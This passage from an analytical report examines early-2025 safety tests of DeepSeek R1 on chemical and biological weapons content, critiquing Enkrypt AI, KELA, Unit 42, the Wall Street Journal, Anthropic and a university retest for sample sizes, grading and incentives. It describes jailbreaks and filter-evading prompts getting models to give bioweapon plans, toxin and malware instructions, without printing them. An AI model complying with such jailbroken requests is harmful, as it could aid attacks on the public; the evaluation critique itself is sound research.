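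Enkrypt AI has since adopted a stricter definition. According to its *Risk Category Catalog*, the firm now tests for "synthesis routes, weaponization methods, or acquisition strategies" in its CBRN category, which also covers radiological and nuclear materials. The mustard answer contains none of these. Under this definition, R1's January 2025 rate would probably have been lower, but the rates for o1, Claude and GPT-4o might have fallen too, so the effect on the ratio is unknown.

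### What the firm did not disclose

Enkrypt AI did not disclose several things that a reader would need in order to check the 13%:

- how many queries it used, and how they divided among the three subjects
- the queries themselves, except for the one about mustard gas
- who or what graded the answers, and by what rule
- how many times it tried each query, and at what settings
- any margin of error
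- which version of R1 it tested, and how it reached the model

Withholding the queries is reasonable, since some of them may be dangerous. It would have cost the firm nothing to publish the rest.

Grading errors matter more here than in Cisco's test because the rates are so low. Even HarmBench's grader disagreed with humans about 7% of the time, nearly twice the rate of harmful replies implied for o1. Suppose a grader wrongly marked 3% of harmless replies as harmful and made no other mistakes. Then o1's true rate would be about 0.7% and R1's about 10%, so R1's rate would be about 14 times o1's and the firm would have understated the gap. A grader could also exaggerate the gap. If it marked any detailed answer about a poison as harmful, a model that gives long scientific explanations would look more dangerous than one that gives short answers. The report doesn't show which kind of mistake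 was more common.

Enkrypt AI now sells its testing as an automated service that writes the prompts, runs them and judges the replies, as its *Red Teaming* explains. Its January 2025 testing may have worked much the same way, but the firm has not said so.

Enkrypt AI didn't specify which version of R1 it tested, which matters because it used the name loosely. On the day of the press release, it also published *Introducing Safety Aligned DeepSeek R1 Model* (2025), a blog post saying that retraining for safety had moved "DeepSeek R1" from 69th to 12th place on its leaderboard. The firm had actually retrained one of the small distilled models, with 8 billion parameters, as the download page for its *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-ENK-Aligned* confirms. The January report names only "deepseek-r1" and never mentions distillation, so the firm most likely tested the full model, but it may have done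 so with or without DeepSeek's risk control system.

### How uncertain is the ratio?

Chance in the choice of queries can have a large effect on a ratio when one of the rates is small. If R1 gives a harmful answer to a out of n queries and another model to b out of n, a standard 95% interval for the ratio a/b is

$$\exp\left(\ln\frac{a}{b}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n}}\right)$$

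The term 1/b contributes most of the uncertainty. If the firm used 100 queries per model, R1 would have given 13 harmful answers and o1 would have given 4. The ratio would be 3.25 and the square root about 0.55, which gives an interval from 1.1 to 9.6. R1 might therefore be barely worse than o1 or nearly ten times worse. Two more harmful answers from o1 would lower the ratio to 2.2, and two fewer would raise it to 6.5.

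With 1,000 queries, R1 would have 130 successes and o1 about 37. The interval would then run from 2.5 to 5.0, and chance would not be a reasonable explanation for the difference.

The firm also reported a toxic-language rate of 6.68%. If that is a simple count of successes divided by the number of prompts, the test used at least 374 prompts (25 successes out of 374). The two tests need not be the same size, but the firm may have used a similar number of CBRN queries, so the table includes a row for 400.

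| Queries per model | R1 and o1: harmful answers | Ratio (95% interval) | R1 and GPT-4o: harmful answers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 and 4 | 3.3 (1.1–9.6) | 13 and 7 | 1.9 (0.8–4.5) |
| 400 | 52 and 15 | 3.5 (2.0–6.1) | 52 and 26 | 2.0 (1.3–3.1) |
| 1,000 | 130 and 37 | 3.5 (2.5–5.0) | 130 and 65 | 2.0 (1.5–2.7) |

R1 does worse than o1 in every row, so that part of the claim is probably right unless the test was very small. The comparison with GPT-4o is less certain, because at 100 queries its interval includes 1, which means the two models could have been equally vulnerable. These calculations treat each model's queries as a separate sample. If the firm gave every model the same queries, as seems likely, a paired comparison could narrow the intervals somewhat.

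The intervals only account for chance in the choice of queries. They don't correct for a poor definition of harm or a biased grader, and adding more queries wouldn't either.

In July 2025, Enkrypt AI criticised Microsoft's leaderboard for publishing scores without confidence intervals, because small differences in rank "may be statistically meaningless noise". It also objected that Microsoft used only direct requests and did not separate mild violations from severe ones. All three criticisms seem to apply to Enkrypt AI's own CBRN test of R1. Its public ranking of models, the *Safety Leaderboard*, defines each risk score as the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and its explanation of the scores omits sample sizes and margins of error.

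### What the firm sells

Enkrypt AI ended its report by recommending that companies that want to use R1 give the model extra safety training, test it continuously, add guardrails (filters that block harmful inputs and outputs) and monitor its use. Enkrypt AI sells all of these. On its sales page for safety training, *LLM Safety Alignment Offering*, the company promises to cut a model's risk by 70%.

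The blog post about the retrained model was also a sales pitch. Enkrypt AI claimed that the training had reduced the small model's CBRN risk by 69%, and that its own guardrails could block 99% of attacks. The firm had used its own test to find the model's weaknesses, generated training data aimed at those weaknesses, and then measured the improvement with its own risk scores. Training aimed at the weaknesses a test finds will usually improve the score on that test, whether or not the model is safer more generally, so an outside test would have been better evidence.

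A firm with these products benefits from a finding that R1 is dangerous but fixable, but 13% is surely too low to be a figure invented to frighten people. The incentive is easier to see in how the press release presented the result.

### The later CBRN study

Later in 2025, Enkrypt AI ran a much more detailed test of ten models and announced the results in *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*. A revised version, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), appeared that October as a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It describes tests from the second quarter of the year.

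Kumar and colleagues did not test R1 or any other DeepSeek model. The ten models they tested came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral, and only GPT-4o was also in the January report. They gave no reason for leaving DeepSeek out. Open weights can't have been the reason, since they tested two of Meta's open models.

The paper discloses most of the details that were missing in January. Kumar and colleagues wrote 200 prompts, 50 for each CBRN category (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). They added 180 prompts from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written attacks published by Scale AI. Each model received every prompt in three forms: as a direct request, with the text altered to evade filters, and inside a known jailbreak. The paper lists the models tested and their settings, including a temperature of 0, but the prompts remain private.

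Two people graded each answer and settled their disagreements through arbitration. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They sorted the answers into eight types, of which three count as harmful. These are giving the content outright, giving it with a warning, and merely repeating harmful material from the prompt. Repeating the prompt adds nothing to what the user already knew, so even the improved method counts some useless answers as successes. Kumar and colleagues did not say that the graders were weapons specialists or that anyone checked the answers for accuracy.

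The median success rate across the ten models was 33.8% for direct requests and 86.0% for the jailbreak on the firm's own prompts. The lower figure is more than twice R1's 13% in January, but the prompts and the definition of harm had changed, so the difference doesn't show that R1 was safer than the typical model in the later study. A CBRN rate means little outside the test that produced it. Both studies included GPT-4o, but that doesn't make their results comparable, since a ratio between R1 and GPT-4o on one set of questions may not hold on another.

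Kumar and colleagues were also more cautious about what such answers can do. They cited earlier studies by OpenAI and Anthropic as finding that AI models increased a person's ability to create biological threats at most slightly, and they wrote that a lack of practical skill is a barrier as well as a lack of information. They criticised other tests for mainly checking whether a model can recall facts, which is what the firm's mustard gas question checks.

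The paper has some of the same problems as the January report. Its abstract gives success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model, but its conclusion gives 13% and 94%. The abstract's figures seem to pair Claude's lowest rate under any attack with Mistral's highest, which makes the gap as wide as possible. CIO Influence's *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study*, which covers the earlier version, gives a range of 18.9% to 84.3% but lists Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%, below the bottom of that range. The paper's reference list also credits WMDP to the wrong people, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

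These slips are much easier to catch in the later study because it gives its sample sizes and methods. For example, readers can calculate that a single rate based on 200 prompts has a margin of error of at most about seven percentage points. They can't do this for the January report on R1.

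## The Wall Street Journal and the security firms: bioweapon plans and toxin instructions

Cisco and Enkrypt AI measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, while The Wall Street Journal and three security firms (KELA, Unit 42 and CalypsoAI) reported specific answers. Three of these concerned biological or chemical harm: plans for a bioweapon attack, instructions for modifying bird flu, and instructions for making toxins. KELA obtained the toxin instructions. It is less clear who obtained the other two, or how good any of the three were.

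### The Journal's test

Schechner opened his article with the bird flu instructions, a manifesto in defence of Hitler and a social-media campaign to promote self-harm among teenagers. He wrote that DeepSeek's app was easier to coax into discussing such things than its leading American competitors, and that R1 was more susceptible to jailbreaking than ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. He credited the testing to "AI safety experts and The Wall Street Journal".

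R1 did refuse some direct requests. Tech Monitor, a technology news site that summarised the article, gives two examples, neither of them about weapons. When a reporter asked R1 to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, it rejected the idea as false and harmful, and it directed users who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines. Schechner also wrote, as background on the industry, that the major developers' apps, including DeepSeek's, refuse direct requests to explain how to make weapons of mass destruction. This is consistent with Enkrypt AI's finding that R1 withstood 87% of the firm's CBRN queries, which were probably direct requests.

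Jailbreaks got past these refusals. According to Tech Monitor, R1 then supplied plans for a bioweapon attack, phishing emails with malware, an antisemitic manifesto and the self-harm campaign. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, lists the same four items in *DeepSeek R1 is more vulnerable to manipulation than other AI models* and adds that ChatGPT refused the same requests.

Neither site says what the "plans for a bioweapon attack" contained, although Mezha uses the more specific-sounding word "instructions". The plans could have been anything from a laboratory method for producing a named pathogen to the sort of outline a thriller writer might produce, in which somebody releases an unspecified germ in a crowded place. Both sites quote from the self-harm campaign but describe the bioweapon answer only by its subject.

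The bird flu item is just as vague. "Instructions to modify" a bird flu virus could mean a loose summary of the extensive published research on how these viruses change, which would be almost useless to an attacker. It could also mean a protocol that a trained virologist could follow, which would be among the most serious things any chatbot had produced by early 2025.

### Who obtained the biological answers

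The Journal's own reporters probably obtained the bioweapon plans. Mezha and Kowatek both list them among the results of the newspaper's independent tests. Tech Monitor doesn't name the tester and attributes the answer only to "controlled experiments", but it credits the three security firms with other results: Unit 42 with instructions for an incendiary device, CalypsoAI with advice on evading the police, and KELA with malware. By elimination, this also suggests that the plans came from tests by the Journal or by an expert whom Tech Monitor doesn't name.

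It is unclear whether the Journal or the AI safety experts ran the bird flu test, because Schechner credits them jointly and neither Mezha nor Tech Monitor mentions bird flu. The newspaper repeated the joint credit a few days later in the description of a podcast episode, The Wall Street Journal's *Dangerous Content Can Be Coaxed From DeepSeek* (2025), which promised more on what Schechner found in the tests.

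The two items may describe the same answer. A reporter who had obtained plans for an attack with modified bird flu could easily have mentioned the virus in the first line and the attack further down. In that case, the Journal's article contains one biological answer, not two.

It matters who obtained the bird flu instructions, because a biosecurity specialist would have had some idea whether they were sound, while a reporter would have had to ask someone. The phrase "AI safety experts" doesn't establish whether the testers could judge the instructions, because most people who test chatbots for a living are not virologists.

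### KELA and the toxins

KELA made the clearest claim that R1 had produced chemical or biological content, but supplied the least evidence for it. The firm's summary refers to "detailed instructions for creating toxins and explosive devices". Further down, KELA wrote only one sentence on the subject, saying that other requests had produced instructions for bombs, explosives and "untraceable toxins". It printed screenshots of R1's malware, money laundering advice, fraudulent emails and a table of steps for building an attack drone, but showed none of the toxin answer.

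The missing details include the toxin's name and type. Strictly, a toxin is a poison made by a living thing, which would put it on the border between biology and chemistry, but many people use the word for any poison. "Untraceable" suggests a poison for killing one person without getting caught, which would be serious but would not make it a weapon of mass destruction. R1 may also have just repeated the word from KELA's request.

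After R1 produced its apparently false table of private details about OpenAI staff, KELA warned that users could not rely on the model for credible information in such cases, but it didn't extend that warning to the toxin instructions. KELA specialises in cybercrime, so its staff could judge a malicious script far better than a method for making a poison.

KELA switched on the chat service's web search for some of its requests, including those about the drone and the OpenAI employees. A model with web search can take its answer from pages that anyone could find. KELA did not say whether search was on for the toxin request. If it was, R1 may have added little beyond saving the user time finding and reading such pages.

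KELA also called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, partly because a jailbreak from early 2023 still worked on R1, while OpenAI had since patched at least its original wording in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That is a fair criticism of DeepSeek, which released R1 two years later without blocking a publicly known jailbreak. But KELA described no attempt to get toxin instructions from ChatGPT, so it offered no comparison on this subject. When Meyer repeated the toxin claim in Fortune two days later, he reported no independent check of it.

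### Unit 42 and CalypsoAI

Unit 42 published its report on Thursday 30 January, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* lists seven test scenarios. Five were about computer crime: software that records keystrokes, data theft, phishing emails and two kinds of attack code. The other two were about an incendiary device and methamphetamine production.

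None of these is a biological or chemical weapon. An incendiary device injures people by burning them, not by poisoning them as a chemical weapon does. Methamphetamine is a drug, although HarmBench would count it in the same category as chemical weapons. The research group said its tests had obtained restricted information on every type of subject it tried, but it named no toxin, pathogen or chemical agent.

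Unit 42 also did not test the full R1 for its published examples, but used one of the largest and most popular distilled models. Axios nonetheless wrote that Unit 42 had jailbroken "DeepSeek's R1 model". The distinction is important because the distilled models, unlike the full R1, began as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Any tendency a distilled model has to refuse may come partly from the company that built the original, and DeepSeek's extra training may have weakened it.

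Sam Rubin, a senior vice-president at Unit 42, gave the Journal a stronger statement than his colleagues had published. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying, "DeepSeek is more vulnerable to jailbreaking than other models." He added that his team had achieved jailbreaks "at a much faster rate" and that the model lacked minimum guardrails.

Rubin may well have been right about the comparison, since his group had used the same jailbreaks on other companies' models. But Unit 42's January report mentioned only "high bypass/jailbreak rates" and gave no figures for DeepSeek or anyone else. "Faster" could mean fewer attempts, fewer messages per attempt or less time, and each would need a different measurement. The remark about guardrails goes too far, because the model did have one, though it was easy to get around. The first screenshot in Unit 42's report shows the model declining a direct request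 for a phishing email on ethical grounds.

CalypsoAI's result is the least detailed of the three. Tech Monitor reports only that the firm received advice on evading law enforcement, without saying which crime it concerned or how CalypsoAI obtained it. Nothing in that description links the advice to biological or chemical weapons.

Of the security firms' results, only the toxin instructions KELA obtained concerned biological or chemical weapons. The other demonstrations involved ordinary crime. They are evidence that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's models generally, which Cisco showed more systematically a day after Unit 42's report.

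### The chemical example in the press

No other news organisation appears to have obtained details of a chemical agent from its own test of R1 in early 2025. The example journalists repeated most, R1's explanation of mustard gas, came from Enkrypt AI's test, as Computer Weekly made clear. Enkrypt AI's list of press coverage includes a headline that credits researchers with finding that DeepSeek can "explain mustard gas". Dyos wrote about chemical recipes, but he was describing Cisco's test.

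At least one other newsroom tested the model itself. Fortune (2025) ran the smallest Llama-based distillation, with eight billion parameters, on a laptop and asked it about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The small model was willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and it answered a request about President Xi Jinping that the online R1 had not answered. The test did not involve weapons, but it showed that two models released under one name could treat the same sensitive request differently. Three days later, Unit 42 assumed that the hosted versions would behave like the one it had tested.

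### What one conversation proves

A single harmful answer proves that the model can give one. This refutes any claim that the model reliably refuses such requests, and it gives the developer a specific fault to fix. It also matters to an attacker, who may be able to reuse a jailbreak that has worked once or share it.

A single successful attempt is almost no evidence of how often the model gives such answers. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100% if the tester made only that attempt, and from about 0.1% to 25% if it was the only success in 20 attempts. Neither KELA nor the summaries of the Journal's article give the number of attempts behind an answer, so a reader can't choose between these two ranges.

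Testers also choose which conversations to publish, and they are more likely to publish harmful answers than refusals. A tester who keeps trying will probably get a harmful answer even from a model that usually refuses, and readers can't tell that answer from one given by a model that always complies. Cisco avoided part of this problem by choosing its 50 requests in advance.

Failed jailbreaks are mostly missing from these reports. Mezha and Tech Monitor mention safeguards against direct requests, but neither they nor KELA describe a jailbreak that R1 resisted. There may have been none, since Cisco's program got through on all 50 of its requests in the same week. But the reports aren't enough to confirm that, because a tester who failed several times before succeeding could have published the same thing.

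Unit 42 came closest to describing a failure. It said that the model first answered a question about malware with a general overview, without the details needed to build anything, and produced working detail only after further prompts. It also described one piece of attack code as "semi-rudimentary". This account is useful because it distinguishes an answer that is merely on topic from one that somebody could use. The Journal's summaries don't show whether the bioweapon plan went beyond a general overview.

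Schechner wrote about DeepSeek's "app", and the Journal's podcast description refers to "the chatbot", so the reporters probably used DeepSeek's own service, as KELA did. If so, any filter running at the time also failed to block the answers they received. The outside experts may have used another version, and because they and the reporters are credited jointly, it is unclear which group got which answers.

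### ChatGPT's refusals

The strongest part of the Journal's test is that the reporters gave ChatGPT the same prompts and it refused. Without that step, the article would have shown only that R1 could be jailbroken, which was true of every leading model. (The summaries differ slightly here. Mezha and Kowatek say the prompts were the same, while Tech Monitor calls them "similar" and says that other Western models refused too.)

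The comparison still favours ChatGPT, because the reported prompts were ones that had already worked on R1. For example, two models might each comply with half of a large set of jailbreaks, with no relation between which ones work on each model. If a tester keeps only the jailbreaks that worked on the first model and tries them on the second, the second will refuse half of them. The first model will appear to have failed every time and the second only half the time, though they are equally easy to jailbreak. A fairer test would also start with prompts that had worked on ChatGPT and try them on R1.

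The sample is also tiny, with only four harmful items listed in the summaries. A model that complied with 30% of such prompts would still refuse all four about one time in four, so refusing them all doesn't rule out a considerable weakness. Cisco's results also suggest a weakness. When its program could keep trying, it succeeded on 86% of requests against GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

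These results are compatible, because ChatGPT could refuse a jailbreak copied from the internet and still fail against a program that searched for new ones. OpenAI had had two years of public jailbreaks to train against, and researchers cited by Axios said American models had become harder to trick, though not immune. In January 2025, R1 was probably easier than ChatGPT to jailbreak for a person with little skill trying a few known methods, but the gap may have been much smaller for a determined attacker.

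### Checking an answer that nobody can read

Reporters are right to withhold the text of a bioweapon plan. Printing an accurate plan could help someone carry it out, and a reporter who can't tell whether a plan is accurate should assume that it might be. But without the text, readers can't check whether the plan was dangerous or nonsense.

The testers could have made their results easier to assess without revealing dangerous details. They could have reported the number of attempts, the date, the model version and whether web search was on. They could also have asked a specialist whether the answer was correct and how much a trained person would still have needed to work out. KELA mentioned no specialist review of the toxin instructions, and neither Tech Monitor nor Mezha mentions one for the bioweapon plans. A later New York Times report, reprinted in Malaysia's Star as *AI bots told scientists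 how to make biological weapons* (2026), did name a specialist. In it, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman describes a different chatbot's answers and asks the newspaper to withhold the name of the pathogen.

DeepSeek could presumably have checked some of the answers, since conversations in its app pass through its servers. Schechner could not reach the company, and it did not respond to Axios about the security firms' findings. Schechner noted that DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024, which included a pledge to test their models for safety. Without a reply from DeepSeek, it remained unclear whether the company had tested R1 for weapons content before the release or considered the reported answers harmful.

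## Anthropic's unpublished bioweapons test

Anthropic's test of DeepSeek first became public in two sentences of Dario Amodei's interview on the ChinaTalk podcast. Late in the interview, the host, Jordan Schneider, asked Amodei whether he wanted to say anything to DeepSeek. Amodei praised the company's engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously. He then said that Anthropic runs national security tests on models, including one for whether a model can produce bioweapons information that is missing from Google or hard to find in a textbook. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" to stop it.

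In the same answer, he said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though new models might be later in 2025 or in 2026. He was therefore warning DeepSeek mainly about its next models, which it might also release without safeguards.

Muchai's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was 'the worst'* opened by saying that the information "could be dangerous in the near future", which kept Amodei's forecast but left out his judgment that models weren't dangerous yet. Muchai also named R1, which Amodei had not done, and wrote that DeepSeek had generated uncommon information about bioweapons. Amodei had said only that it lacked blocks against generating such information.

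### Information that is hard to find

Amodei had used a similar standard in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making bioweapons require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. He added that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of these steps, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The standard he gave on the podcast is slightly looser, because the information only has to be hard to find in a textbook.

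Both versions are much stricter than the definitions of harm in the other early tests of R1. Enkrypt AI's mustard gas question and many HarmBench requests would not qualify, because Amodei's standard is meant to capture what a model provides beyond what a search engine does.

But a question can meet this standard even if the model's answer is wrong. When the correct answer isn't on Google, a model may piece it together from scattered research papers or invent something plausible. Invention is a bigger risk here than with ordinary questions because the model has probably seen less text on the subject. Graders can't easily look up the answer either, so the rarer the information, the more the result depends on expert graders. Amodei did not say whether anyone had checked DeepSeek's answers.

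### What "worst" measured

Amodei attributed DeepSeek's last-place ranking to its lack of blocks. He didn't claim that its answers were more accurate than other models' or that any of them contained rare information. A model that answered every question with nonsense would also have had no blocks and would have ranked last too.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a safety document from 24 February 2025, describes biology tests that include virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, red-teaming by experts and trials with human participants. Where possible, the company ran these on a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. That version presumably had few blocks or none, so Amodei must have been comparing models in the form their developers released.

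His remark also has no bearing on chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the American and British AI safety institutes.

Amodei left out most of what a listener would need to interpret the ranking:

- which DeepSeek model Anthropic tested, since he spoke of "the DeepSeek models" and could have meant V3 as well as R1
- whether Anthropic ran the bare model or used DeepSeek's own service
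- how many questions it asked, and whether it disguised them
- who judged the replies, and by what rule
- which other models it had tested, and how they scored

The significance of "worst" could depend on which other models Anthropic tested. Last place would be less striking if Anthropic had mostly tested its own models, which it trains to refuse such questions, than if it had tested models from every major developer. Amodei gave no percentage for any model, and the figures that some readers later attached to his remark come from Cisco's test.

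### What Anthropic published later

Anthropic named the model a month after the podcast, in its 6 March recommendations to the White House on AI policy. It wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization in early tests, even when the wording showed clearly malicious intent (Anthropic, 2025). These were probably the tests Amodei had described.

"Most" is weaker than "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", which taken literally means that R1 answered everything. Amodei may have exaggerated in conversation, or he may have used "blocks" to mean the filters around a model and not its own refusals. The reference to malicious wording suggests that Anthropic made direct requests, which is hard to reconcile with Schechner's statement that DeepSeek's app refuses direct requests of this kind. Anthropic may have tested the model without the app's filters, or it may have asked about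 narrow technical steps, which a model may not recognise as part of a weapon.

In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". This is close to Amodei's point about current models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* included the point, describing R1's willingness to answer as "not an immediate threat".

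Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the first figures on 25 June 2025, when he appeared before the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) reported results for the original R1 and for R1-0528, an updated version that DeepSeek had released in late May.

| Model | Released | Score on pandemic pathogen tests (out of 100) | Refusals on 24 weaponization questions |
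|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | about 17 | not given |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 50 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 | 12 or 13 |

(Clark gave 13 and 12 refusals for "Claude 4 models" without saying which model had which.)

### R1's knowledge of pathogens

The score in the table combines several tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. The original R1 scored about a third as high as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released a month later. Clark judged R1 roughly comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was released in June 2024.

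These scores support Amodei's view that R1 was not yet dangerous, especially alongside Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7. Participants in those trials had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the model helped novices somewhat in one study, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. If Claude 3.7 couldn't help a novice write a workable plan, R1 probably couldn't either.

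That conclusion is an inference from one model to another, because Anthropic did not report a trial of this kind for R1. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by DeepSeek. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people used either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. A trial with groups that small would detect only a large effect.

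Clark reported that on the hardest questions from one test about biological weaponization, both R1 and the Claude models beat human experts, and R1 beat the newest Claude models. Clark called this an "interesting exception" and gave no scores. There may have been so few of these questions that R1 came out ahead by chance. Refusals could also have lowered Claude's scores if Anthropic tested the released versions, which Clark did not specify. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that R1 answered freely only because it had no useful information to give.

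Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that beating experts on a written test may not translate into real-world ability. It was unsure how much of a barrier the need for hands-on laboratory skill is, because some of the experts it consulted thought others overstated it.

Amodei's own company came close to fulfilling his forecast. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic as calling the step "precautionary and provisional". That month, a former OpenAI researcher who had led the company's work on dangerous capabilities wrote in Lawfare that people could no longer count on AI systems being too weak to be dangerous. The researcher asked what would happen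 when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available. By Clark's figures, R1-0528 was still far from being such a model.

### Four refusals out of 24

The refusal counts are the closest thing to a published version of the test Amodei described, but they are for R1-0528, not the model released in January. Subject-matter experts had rated the 24 questions as "concerning". Clark called them "expert-level", which doesn't necessarily mean that their answers can't be found on Google.

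With so few questions, the refusal rates are imprecise. R1-0528 refused 17% of them, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 37%. The interval for the Claude model that refused 12 is 29% to 71%. If two models were equally likely to refuse, and their results were separate samples, a gap as wide as 4 versus 12 refusals would occur by chance about 3% of the time. R1-0528 was therefore probably less cautious than Claude, but the test was too small to measure the difference precisely.

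The same figures show that the Claude 4 models failed to refuse about half of the questions. Representative Haley Stevens nevertheless wrote to Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 10 September with the counts of 13 and 12 but did not point out that they contradicted her claim. He had told the committee in June that Anthropic expected a model to refuse at least 50% of such questions. One of the Claude models only just met that threshold.

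Clark didn't explain why half would be enough. Some of the questions may have had legitimate uses in research. If so, a model that refused all 24 would be too strict. It is also unclear whether his counts reflect the filters that Anthropic places around Claude. If they don't, a user of the finished product might have received fewer answers than the counts suggest.

Clark also wrote in September that the R1 models lacked the capabilities to create "materially new national security risks", though they often complied with harmful requests. Neither he nor the March filing gave a refusal rate for the original R1, so there is still no published figure for the result Amodei announced in February.

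### A specialist and a competitor

Anthropic was better placed than most of the other early testers to judge answers about biological weapons. In 2023, it hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of Claude, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later shared its full biology results with outside evaluators but withheld some from the public because it considered them too sensitive.

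Anthropic also had a good reason to keep its questions private. Clark argued that developers can train their models to pass a test once it is public. That justifies withholding the questions, but not the number of questions or refusals. A figure like "four out of 24" would not help an attacker, and Anthropic could have released the same kind of figure for R1 in February.

Anthropic had a clear commercial interest, because it competed with DeepSeek, and a clear political one, because it wanted the American government to restrict DeepSeek's supply of chips. The week before the podcast, Amodei had published an essay calling export controls one of America's "most powerful tools", NBC DFW reported. In the interview, he argued that the controls could help the United States stay up to two years ahead of China, and that American companies could use perhaps six months of that lead to make their models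 safe. A capable Chinese model with no safeguards was a convenient example for this argument. He was still campaigning a year later, when he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

The link between the test and the policy is weaker than Anthropic made it sound. When Stevens asked what Congress should do about models that lack safeguards, Clark first suggested stopping DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it needed to overtake American developers. This might delay a more capable DeepSeek model, but it wouldn't make any DeepSeek model refuse more often. His other suggestion, government testing of foreign models before they spread, fits the finding better. So does Amodei's advice to DeepSeek on the podcast, where he said he would be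 happy for the company to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

Anthropic's repeated statements that R1 was not dangerous also helped its own argument, so they can't be treated simply as admissions against its interest. Clark told Congress that R1 was about six months behind the American frontier and that export controls were holding China back, and a weak R1 supported that case. Two results that reflect badly on Anthropic deserve more trust, because a company inventing results to embarrass a competitor would be unlikely to include them. The Claude 4 models failed to refuse about half of the weaponization questions, and R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest ones.

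## University and government retests of R1

Most of the first testers sold security products or competed with DeepSeek, and few published enough to let readers check their rates. University researchers reported a retest of R1 in April 2025, and a US government agency published another in September. The April study includes the rate at which R1 gives harmful answers to undisguised HarmBench requests, which Cisco's test lacked.

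Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, tested R1 on 200 direct requests from HarmBench. The team worked mainly at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Safety was one part of their long paper on how R1 reasons about subjects ranging from arithmetic to sentence structure. They left out the copyright requests, as Cisco apparently did, and compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weights models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

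Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, graded the answers. On requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, it flagged 46.4% of R1's answers as harmful, compared with 3.6% for both V3 and Gemma and 7.1% for Llama.

### Thirteen answers out of 28

The paper gives percentages without counts, but all four chemical and biological rates fit a whole number of answers out of 28: 13 for R1, two for Llama, and one each for V3 and Gemma. The rates in the other five categories also fit whole numbers of answers, and the inferred totals for the six categories add up to 200 requests.

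| HarmBench category | Requests | R1 | V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Illegal activities | 58 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 36 | 27 | 1 |

A sample of 28 requests is still small, though it is about four times the number of chemical and biological requests Cisco probably used. R1's 46.4% rate is only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 66%.

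The gap between R1 and V3 is much more certain. Both models received the same requests, so at least 12 requests produced a harmful answer from R1 but not from V3, and at most one produced a harmful answer only from V3. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful answers, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. Most comparisons on this subject in the early tests were far less clear.

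Chemical and biological requests made up 14% of the set but accounted for half of the difference between DeepSeek's two models (12 of the 24 extra harmful answers). On cybercrime and misinformation, the two models gave harmful answers about equally often.

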